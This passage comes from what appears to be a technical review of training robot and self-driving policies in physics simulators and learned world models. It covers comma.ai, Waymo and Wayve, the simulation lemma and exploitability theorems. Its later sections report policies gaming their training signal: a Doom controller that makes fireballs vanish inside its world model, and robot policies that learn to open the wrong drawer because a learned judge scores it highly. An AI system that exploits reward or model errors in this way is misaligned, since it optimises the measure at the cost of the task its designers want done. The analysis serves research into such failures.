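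Far more simulated data may help. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in rooms generated by a rule-based program. Its main policy succeeded in 79.2 percent of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2 percent for pi-0.5, which was trained on real data. The paper attributes this lead to the data, but a policy with pi-0's architecture, trained on the same simulated data, reached only 46.5 percent, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal. Opening doors was harder. A specialised policy succeeded in two of nine trials, though hardware faults affected some of them.

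Adding real data to simulated data may still help, though the evidence here is weak. In *InstructMove* (2026), a policy trained on 2,000 simulated demonstrations lifted the right object in 15 of 50 real trials. Adding 200 real demonstrations raised that to 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

World Labs has published the most ambitious results, but they are self-reported and include few numbers. In July 2026, the company acquired SceniX, a robot simulation company. The Chinese news report *李飞飞，收购了一家机器人仿真公司* (周, 2026) describes SceniX's product as a hybrid simulator with detailed models of contact, including friction and how materials deform under pressure. A week after the acquisition, World Labs presented policies trained entirely in reconstructed scenes. It checks each reconstruction by running the same actions in simulation and in reality and comparing the results.

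According to World Labs, policies for five tasks each ran for an hour on a real robot without human intervention. The tasks were routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging cables, moving test tubes, and picking single markers and pencils out of clutter. Cables and tight-fitting tubes are hard to simulate, so these runs are impressive if they are typical. But World Labs gives no success rates or numbers of attempts for them. An hour without a failure would put the true failure rate probably below 2.5 percent if each attempt took 30 seconds, but the rate could be as high as 14 percent if each took three minutes. The policies used no real training data, but the company recorded real demonstrations of the tasks to build the simulations.

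### Which tasks suit which approach

Physics engines have the clearest advantage in walking. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely transfer to real robots without further training. The main forces in walking act on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Li and colleagues' learned model matched this performance on the ANYmal robot, but its training data came from a physics simulator.

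For rigid objects, both approaches work. Choi and colleagues' 75 percent is close to the 68 percent Sharma and colleagues reached with a learned world model on a similar arm, but the tasks and starting policies were different. In Sharma and colleagues' own comparison, the learned model beat a hand-built simulator on three of four tasks. Neither experiment compared generated scenes with a learned model on the same tasks. Simulation is also moving into more precise work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own account, describes using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables.

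Learned models have an advantage with soft materials, at least in principle, and practice inside Ctrl-World improved towel folding on a real robot. World Labs' cable tasks suggest that a physics-based approach can also handle some soft objects. Evidence on liquids is thin for both approaches, since Jang and colleagues' pouring scores included partial credit.

Training a robot for cluttered homes takes varied scenes, and a learned model can start from a single photograph of a new room. But a physics engine stores a mug's position even when a cereal box hides it, while a video model can lose the mug once it is no longer in the recent frames. Running generated scenes in a physics engine could combine variety with a lasting record of each object. So far, however, Choi and colleagues have tested only pick-and-place tasks, partly because EmbodiedGen can reliably generate only some types of object.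 They have not tested opening cupboards and drawers or handling bags, which are also common tasks in a kitchen.

### Can simulator building scale?

The main objection to physics engines is the labour they require. Tobin and colleagues call system identification slow and error-prone, and World Labs says that building a simulation for each task has traditionally been costly and hard to scale. The work may not last, either. When Akkaya and colleagues retested an older block-turning policy after changing the hand and its simulator, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4. A learned model can improve with more recordings, without anyone having to find the faulty equation.

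Generative models partly address this objection. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) aims to replace the fixed scenes and small object collections of earlier simulators with scenes generated on demand. Building a room then takes less work, but someone still has to make sure the physics is accurate.

Supporters of physics engines reply that explicit physics can be inspected and corrected. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the simulated fingers bent differently from the real ones, so they added a tendon and pulleys to the model. They also bevelled the edges of the simulated Rubik's cube's pieces by 1.425 millimetres because the cube jammed too easily. A learned model has no such parts to adjust. According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), it typically fails by generating a future that doesn't match the robot's actions, and correcting that usually takes more data or filtering.

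Both of OpenAI's repairs needed an expert to recognise the problem, and critics object to this labour. The amount of labour depends on how often such repairs are needed. A corrected finger model works in every scene that uses the same hand, but friction may have to be measured again for a new object. Physics engines should therefore scale best when one robot handles many similar rigid objects, and worst when each new place brings unfamiliar materials.

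## Driving policies trained on generated roads

A world model for driving can learn from far more data than most robot tasks provide. Cars with cameras are on the road all day, and each recording includes the car's own movements. comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, trained its 2026 world model on 2.5 million minutes of its customers' driving, or about 42,000 hours. DreamDojo used a similar amount of human video but had to invent a substitute for robot commands, which human video lacks.

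The physics of driving is also easier to model, because a robot arm has to touch objects to do its job, while a car should normally touch only the road. The hard part is predicting what other road users will do.

Simulation also allows practice in situations too dangerous to stage. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports examples from Baidu's robotaxi business, such as a child darting across the road or a traffic cone sliding into the lane. Baidu tests each new version of its software over more than 700,000 km with a human safety operator before using it to carry passengers, but even that distance may include few such events.

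Researchers have trained driving policies in simulation for years. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) used a hand-built simulator and a network that translated between simulated and real images. On a real lane-following task, its policy drove 3 km between human interventions. This showed that transfer was possible, but the policy was still far too unreliable for practical use.

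### What a recorded drive leaves out

A new policy can be trained by driving through a replay of this footage only as long as it does what the original driver did, because the recorded cars don't react to it. If the policy changes lanes one second earlier, a car in the next lane travelling at 60 km/h covers 17 metres in that second. Its real driver would have braked or made room, but the recorded car keeps to its old path and may pass straight through the policy's car.

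The recording also contains only views from the original car's position. If the policy steers half a metre to the left, there are no images from the new position.

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, accepted the lack of reactions as a deliberate simplification. They split the state into the policy's own car, $e$, and everything else, $w$:

$$e_{t+1} = f(e_t, a_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w^{\text{log}}_{t+1}$$

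The action $a_t$ moves only the policy's car, and the rest of the world follows the log. Calculating the value of every alternative action in a recorded scene therefore takes little computation, and a camera-based policy can learn from those values. The resulting policy ranked first on the leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator in which other traffic does react, with a 25 percent higher score and a fortieth of the data. So a policy can learn a good deal from traffic that doesn't react to it. The simplification should hurt most where the outcome depends on how drivers respond to each other, as when two cars merge into one lane.

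Engineers can create the missing views by reprojection. Software estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image, redraws the points as a camera in a slightly different position would see them, and fills in the gaps. comma.ai trained earlier policies this way. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks. Wrong distance estimates and hidden surfaces cause visible flaws, reflections look wrong at night, and the simulated car typically has to stay within 4 metres of the recorded one. Other cars still don't react to the simulated car. Worse, some of the flaws vary with the car's distance from its recorded position, so the policy can learn to infer the correct steering from the flaws instead of the road.

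### How comma.ai's policy practises

comma.ai's software, openpilot, steers and controls the speed of a customer's own car while the customer supervises. Its world model replaces reprojection with generated video. *openpilot 0.11*, the release post for the March 2026 version, describes the current design. An encoder compresses a narrow and a wide camera view, together 196,608 numbers, into a latent of 16,384. A diffusion network with 2 billion parameters then generates up to seven seconds of driving at five frames per second. Each GPU produces 12.2 frames per second, so it simulates driving about 2.4 times faster than real time.

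The policy is a much smaller network that takes the last two seconds of video as input and outputs steering and acceleration. The program adds disturbances, such as steering errors and delays, and the world model then generates the view from wherever the car ends up. If the car drifts toward the next lane, the lane markings shift in the generated images.

Training then requires the correct action for the position the policy has reached. A human recording can't supply it, because the human driver was never in that position. The world model therefore has a second output, the plan head, which predicts the path to take and is trained on paths that people drove.

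People rarely drift out of their lane, however, so a plan head trained on past frames alone has the same weakness as any imitation policy, and its plan doesn't bring the car back. Goff and colleagues solve this by also giving the world model a short stretch of the recording from a few seconds later, which they call future anchoring. If the car is half a metre too far left now and the later frames show it in the middle of the lane, the plan has to lead back to the middle. In outline,

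$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = F(\hat{o}_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, o_{\text{future}}), \qquad a^{*}_t = P(\hat{o}_{\le t},\, o_{\text{future}}), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\hat{o}_{\le t}),\, a^{*}_t\big)\right]$$

$F$ generates the next view from the actions actually taken, $P$ is the plan head, $a^{*}_t$ is the corrective target, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's choice is from that target. The policy never receives $o_{\text{future}}$, so it must infer the correction from the present view, as it will on the road.

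This is still imitation learning, because it uses no reward and does not search for better actions. Its advantage over ordinary imitation learning is that the policy trains in situations its own actions led to.

Goff and colleagues show that future anchoring can make the model change lanes, or turn a traffic light green, so that the generated video reaches the future it was given. Most recorded futures are uneventful, so a rollout that must end in one probably contains few crashes. That would make future anchoring a good way to teach recovery from drift but a poor way to teach what happens after a serious mistake.

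### Generated video against reprojected logs

comma.ai made the change in two steps. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the world model supplied the corrective targets while the training images still came from reprojection. Version 0.11 was the first to use generated images as well. In between, *openpilot 0.10.3* changed the artificial disturbances to begin from zero, because training in the world model required it.

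Reprojection uses geometry to move the camera exactly as commanded, while the world model only approximates the movement. But reprojection could simulate only small changes of speed, so it couldn't show a car pulling away from a stop and settling at highway speed. According to comma.ai, this is why its earlier policies failed to drive reliably at reasonable speeds on highways. The new policy settled on an appropriate speed much more confidently than the earlier ones when started at various speeds on an empty simulated highway.

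The evidence from cars in use is mostly about whether people choose to use the software. openpilot has an Experimental mode, in which the learned policy controls speed, and a conventional cruise control mode. *openpilot 0.11* reports that customers running the early test version now prefer Experimental mode, and that this release has the highest use of that mode so far. People who dislike how a car brakes will switch the mode off, so this suggests that these customers find its driving acceptable on real roads. It is weak evidence of safety, because volunteers for test versions aren't typical drivers and the post gives no rate of interventions or crashes for the old or the new policy. Both release posts also mention "noticeably improved reactivity around parked cars", without giving a number.

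comma.ai expects the policy to stop exploiting flaws as long as it is smaller than the simulator. That may help, but Amigo and colleagues' humanoid policies still exploited flaws in a world model of 1.4 billion parameters.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, so its simulator has to cover situations in which a comma.ai customer would take over. The Waymo World Model, announced in February (Waymo, 2026), adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Genie 3 can generate plausible tornadoes, which Waymo's own cars have presumably rarely encountered.

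Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar readings along with the camera images. The model can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's route, by placing other road users and setting the traffic lights, or by describing the weather and time of day in words. Changing the route addresses the limits of log replay, because engineers can take a drive in which the car yielded and generate what might have happened had it gone first. Reconstruction methods such as Gaussian splatting break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the recording has no images of what lies there. The World Model generates the missing parts.

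Waymo's example scenes include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a truck blocking the road and an encounter with an elephant. They look convincing, but for training, the elephant must also react to a braking car as a real elephant would. Waymo has few if any recordings to check that against.

### Training, testing or both

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes world models for training from those for testing by their function, not their architecture. Companies often blur this distinction, but comma.ai states clearly in its documents that it uses its world model to train the policy it ships.

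Waymo uses its simulator to both train and test driving policies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, with feedback from a learned "Critic", followed by tests of the improved policy in the simulator. The February announcement is vaguer about how the World Model is used, mentioning preparation of the policy for rare situations and a more rigorous safety benchmark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds for training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also links closed-loop simulation, in which traffic reacts, to reinforcement learning, and gives the World Model as its example.

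Waymo probably uses the World Model for both training and testing, but it is unclear how much of the training uses its generated images. Waymo's simulator can also represent a scene as a list of objects and road elements, which takes much less compute to run at scale. A policy could be trained mostly on these lists and given generated camera images only in tests.

The British company Wayve has moved its public emphasis from training toward testing. Wayve (2023) presented GAIA-1 as a research model that would speed up training of its driving policy. Its successor, GAIA-2, generates consistent video from several cameras for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany, and lets engineers specify the car's motion, other road users and the weather. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) gives both training and evaluation as reasons to simulate.

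GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes it as built for evaluating driving systems. According to EVMagz, it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. It mainly produces "what-if" scenarios, in which engineers turn a drive into a dangerous one and see how the policy responds. Wayve's announcements describe GAIA-3 as a test tool and don't establish that the policy in Wayve's cars was trained on GAIA video.

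Baidu is equally explicit about its own model, Apollo World. Its chief architect calls it an "examiner", according to Gasgoo.

### Evidence from the road

Waymo has by far the most road data. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim of ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about the cars but almost none about the World Model. The fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles by the February announcement, so most or all of those 127 million came earlier. The cars also rely on lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate safety layer that checks every planned path, any of which could account for much of the result.

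Simulating a hazard does not guarantee that a car will handle it safely on the road. On April 20, 2026, ten weeks after Waymo published its simulated flood, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive while it worked on a final remedy.

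Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the policy had practised in such floods, or only in slow residential streets like the one in the demonstration. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because some could enter closed construction zones at speed. Vincent (2026), writing about both recalls for the Chinese site DoNews, warns against treating them as simple failures of the world model. A car may enter a closed zone because it missed the sign, which is a perception problem, or because it saw the sign but gave priority to avoiding something else, which is a planning problem. This caution is fair, and it applies equally to crediting the world model for successes.

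Waabi, another self-driving company, comes closest to directly comparing driving in simulation with driving on the road. Axios reports that Waabi runs paired tests and gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 percent, based on how closely the vehicle's simulated driving matches its real driving. Waabi devised the method and calculated the score itself. A high score on ordinary driving would also be weak evidence that the simulator is realistic for the rare events that justify its use, because real examples of those events are hard to obtain for comparison. Waymo says its World Model is the most realistic yet according to internal benchmarks, but it has not published comparable measurements.

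In the same article, robotics professor Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objects to using simulated data to both build and validate these systems. Waymo's design is open to this objection because its policy, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that model wrongly predicts how a cyclist reacts, the policy may learn the error, the simulator may reproduce it and the Critic may fail to flag it. Real driving provides a check from outside the model, and Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace it.

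The evidence lacks a controlled comparison on the road between two copies of the same policy, one trained with generated driving and one without. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) provides part of this comparison, reporting that a policy with further reinforcement learning in the company's world model had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than a strong baseline. But both policies drove in simulation, where training in a world model may give an advantage that disappears on the road.

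A road version could count how often the safety operator intervenes instead of counting crashes, which are so rare that a comparison would take enormous mileage. Suppose Baidu split its 700,000 km evenly between two copies, and operators intervened once every 10,000 km with one and once every 20,000 km with the other. That would give about 35 interventions against 17 or 18, a difference of more than two standard errors. Companies that already test every version on this scale could run the experiment for little more than the cost of training a second policy.

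## How a policy comes to exploit the errors of its world model

Reinforcement learning in a world model reinforces any behavior the model predicts will succeed, even when the predicted success is impossible, as with the jumping box in Amigo and colleagues' humanoid task. Researchers call this model exploitation, and the best-known case comes from a video game.

### The missing fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the game Doom in which an agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They trained the world model on 10,000 rollouts of an agent that moved at random, to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

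In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that are not possible in the actual game. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, it moved so as to make the fireball disappear.

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. At a low temperature the model almost always generates the most likely future, and raising the temperature makes unlikely futures more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the actual game. The figures after ± show the spread across those runs.

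| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the actual game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The controller that scored highest in the actual game had one of the lowest scores in its model.

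The failure at the lowest temperature differs slightly from the fireball trick. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the model never switches from a future in which a monster waits to one in which it fires. Every policy scores close to the maximum, so the scores give training no useful signal for improving the policy. The fireball trick is worse in one respect, because the model does produce fireballs and the policy learns to get rid of them.

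The experiment used a game and a small model that could not keep track of the number of monsters. It shows that exploitation can happen, but not how often it happens with a modern video model and a robot arm. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a robot example in which the world model generates a successful grasp but the real gripper fails at the same task. They attribute this to errors that build up over a rollout and to the policy's actions drifting away from the model's training data as the policy changes.

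### How far a model error can shift a policy's value

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong a model's score for a policy can be when each one-step prediction is only slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024) proved its tightest form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model differs from reality only in its predictions of the next state. The per-step error $d$ is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If a real gripper drops a mug with probability 0.01 at each step and the model's gripper never does, $d$ is 0.01. When the error varies, $d$ is the largest value over all states and actions. The effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. A discount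 factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100.

The bound then takes four steps:

1. The model and reality start in the same state. At each step they keep at least a share $1-d$ of their agreement so far, so after $t$ steps their predictions still overlap in at least $(1-d)^t$ of the probability.
2. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both. The rest can differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected reward at step $t$ differs by at most $1-(1-d)^t$.
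3. Adding up the discounted differences over all steps gives

$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-d)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

4. Substituting $\gamma = 1-1/h$ turns this into

$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{d\,h(h-1)}{1+(h-1)d}$$

With a model error of 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the bound on the reward error is 1 unit out of a possible 11, or about 9 percent. With the same model error and a horizon of 101, the bound rises to 50.5 out of 101, or 50 percent.

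The bound in the original lemma is only the numerator, $d\,h(h-1)$. Its proof adds a new error at every step, even after the errors exceed the total probability. For an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 1,001, the original bound is 10,010, although the largest possible reward is 1,001. The sharper bound is 910.

No smaller bound is possible, because some pairs of environments reach this one exactly. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step it holds the mug, and the horizon is 11. If the mug never slips in the model, the policy's value in the model is 11. If the real mug slips for good with probability 0.01 per step, the real value is 10. The difference is 1, which matches the formula.

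Many robot tasks give a single reward of 1 for success at the end. For these tasks, the second step of the derivation is enough to show that the predicted and real chances of success differ by at most $1-(1-d)^T$ after $T$ actions. With an error of 0.01 per action, the limit is 33 percentage points over the 40 actions of Sharma and colleagues' rollouts.

The analysis so far concerns one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr also consider a learner that finds the best policy in the model and then uses it in reality. That policy can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one. In the 40-action example, the shortfall could reach 66 points.

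### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A model that overrated every policy by 10 points would do no harm in training, because the best policy would still come first. Harm requires a reversed ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this the definition of exploitation. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

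Suppose a firm grip succeeds 80 percent of the time in the real world and a quick, loose grip 50 percent, but the model predicts 85 and 90 percent. Training in the model would then favour the loose grip.

The paper's main theorem is that such a pair always exists, with two exceptions. One is when either reality or the model gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model nearly did at temperature 0.10. The other is when reality and the model rank all policies identically. The theorem also requires the set of policies to include at least one policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities.

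The proof concerns how small changes to a policy affect its real value and its value in the model. If any change raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two values always rise together, and the paper proves that the model must then rank all policies correctly. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't avoid the problem.

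Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the paper asks when a large one is impossible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal an engineer will tolerate, in units of reward. For two policies to differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in the model, the model has to misjudge them by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total, and so at least one of them by more than $\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma rules this out as long as its bound is no greater than $\varepsilon$. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon gives the "safe horizon":

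$$H(\varepsilon, d) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 unit, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{d}$. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. At five actions per second, these horizons last about 2 and 20 seconds. The error has to shrink a hundredfold to make the horizon about ten times longer.

A tolerance of 1 unit is stricter at the longer horizon, where the maximum return is 101 instead of 11. For a task with a single reward of 1 at the end, the same tolerance would be no restriction, because the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 1.

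### From existence to damage

The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's position and camera images vary continuously. This matters for the safe horizon because total variation distance ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If the model predicts with certainty that the mug will end up one millimetre from where it really does, the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, and $d$ is 1. This harmless offset counts as much as a grasp that succeeds only in the model. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 unit is then 2 steps. The formula shows how accuracy and horizon trade off, but it can't be used to certify a video model for a task of useful length.

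The safe horizon is also based on the worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works through several models of a three-state problem with a horizon of 10. One model had an error of 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66 units, although the bound allowed 8.79. A more accurate model, with an error of 0.64, had a larger maximum reversal of 4.35 units. A third, with an error of 0.14, produced no reversals among the policies in the example. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor predictor of how large its reversals will be.

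More importantly, the theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The proof uses two almost identical policies, so the reversal may be tiny. Among nearly optimal policies it has to be small, because they all perform close to the best. Training also starts from one policy and makes a limited number of updates, so it may never reach a pair with a reversal large enough to matter.

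Tests on physical robots show that practice in an exploitable model can still improve a policy. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a two-armed robot practised four tasks in two versions of a world model, one of which had extra training to make its physics more accurate. After practice in the more accurate version, the average success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the starting policy's and 12 points higher than after practice in the ordinary version. Practice in the ordinary version therefore still improved the success rate by about 8 points, though the model's errors reduced the gain by more than half.

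There is some evidence that world model errors do more harm on long tasks, as the safe horizon would suggest. Jiang and colleagues tested WMPO, an earlier method for reinforcement learning in a world model, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Starting from a policy with little training, WMPO raised the success rate from 36.4 to 65.4 percent on one group of tasks but left it at 13.8 percent on the group with the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the world model's unreliability over long rollouts. However, training directly in the benchmark with the same number of attempts reached only 14.6 percent on the long tasks, so those tasks may have been too hard to learn from that amount of data.

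### Where a model has to be right

A world model doesn't have to predict the pattern on the tablecloth correctly to teach a robot to pick up a mug. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a criterion for models. Let $v(s)$ be an estimate of the future reward from state $s$. A policy's Bellman update replaces this estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

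$$(\mathcal{B}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

A model is value equivalent to reality for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$ if it produces the same updates as reality for all of them. Fewer models qualify as policies or functions are added, and in the limit only the true model does. A model that has to match reality's updates for only a few policies can therefore be wrong in many ways.

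Training a world model for value equivalence is useful when the model is too small to represent everything. On simple simulated tasks, such as moving between four rooms or balancing a pole, small models trained this way produced better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state.

A later version of the idea, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy the right total value. If these values are right for every policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the best policy in the model is also optimal in reality. This is consistent with the exploitability theorem, because a model that values every policy in a set correctly also ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent on that set.

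However, the guarantee depends on which policies the model's training covers. If it covers every policy except the only optimal one, the model may undervalue that policy and a learner may choose a worse one. In practice, nobody knows in advance which policies reinforcement learning will try.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a value-based model evaluates new policies. MuZero is a game-playing program whose model predicts rewards, values and likely actions instead of images. The researchers trained 30 copies on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the models' predicted rewards for various policies with the true rewards. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and they were less accurate for policies that differed more from those that collected the training data. MuZero still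 plays well, partly because its search favours actions that its existing policy would take, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

The training objective can also cause errors. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) shows that MuZero-style losses don't always lead to the correct model and value function. Value equivalence explains why a crude model can be good enough for a known set of policies, but it gives little assurance that the model is still good enough once training moves the policy outside that set.

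### Testing a fixed policy and optimizing one

When an engineer tests a policy in a world model it was not trained in, the model's errors are independent of the policy. Some errors raise its score and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Training the policy in the model removes this independence because training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including behavior that scores well because of an error.

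The effect is large even when the errors are modest and random. Suppose 100 policies each really succeed 50 percent of the time, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate for a policy picked in advance is right on average, but the highest of the 100 estimates is about 62.5 percent on average, because the highest of 100 such errors is typically 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate does no harm here, since all the policies are equally good. But if one policy were really 5 points better than the rest, another could easily get a higher estimate by chance.

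Reinforcement learning is a stronger form of selection because it compares many thousands of rollouts and keeps changing the policy. If a wrist movement makes the model predict a successful grasp, later rollouts will contain more of that movement, whether or not it works on the robot. The policy may also reach situations that are rare in the data used to train the model, where its errors tend to be larger. In the Doom experiment, the controller could also use the model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's internal state.

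Comparing a few finished policies in a world model is much safer than training a policy in it. If the real values of ten saved policies all differ from one another by at least twice the simulation lemma's bound, the model can't reverse the order of any two of them. This guarantee doesn't hold during training, because training moves through a continuous range of policies, some of which are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues found that scores in their world model tracked scores on the robot. That result is therefore good evidence that the model can be used to test policies like theirs, but weaker evidence that a policy trained in it by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit its errors.

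Singh's fine-tuned world models predicted better than the original but mostly produced policies that failed. The same distinction may help explain this, because the prediction tests used recorded movements, while the policies could choose their own.

### An overrated failure

A policy can exploit the judge as well as the world model. In a world model the two problems combine because the judge has only generated images to score, and *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that hallucinated images can bias the reward and make training unstable. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the judge's errors by training policies in a physics simulator with a learned reward model, so any false success came from the judge rather than from hallucinated motion.

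In Luo and colleagues' main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The reward model, Robometer, receives the instruction and eight frames of the rollout and outputs a probability of success. They trained the same starting policy separately with rewards from Robometer, another reward model called RoboReward-8B, and the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They tested the starting policy and every trained policy from the same 512 starting situations. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of rollouts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

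| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Robometer could barely distinguish successes from failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer. It scored the success higher 54 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Neither the success rate, which made training with Robometer appear to be working, nor a standard check of the reward model would have revealed this problem. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. Most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little.

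Robometer's average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Many training methods reward a policy for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a rule multiplies the starting probability $\pi_0(\tau)$ of each rollout $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its score $r(\tau)$:

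$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. As a rough example, if every rollout receives the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent of rollouts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while other failures fall from 69 to 47 percent. Wrong-drawer rollouts become more common if the judge scores them higher than the rollouts they replace, even if it scores successes higher still.

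Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they compared Robometer's scores in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

The drawer result also held on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent for the starting policy and 10.0 percent for policies trained with the simulator's record. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two kinds of training is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Robometer training raised the success rate from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, but the robot then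 opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

Stronger optimization can reverse even the gain in success. If wrong-drawer rollouts have the highest scores, further training toward higher scores will eventually replace successes with them. This happened in both runs of a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. The policies settled on the inputs with the highest Robometer scores, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

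## Methods that keep model errors out of the deployed policy

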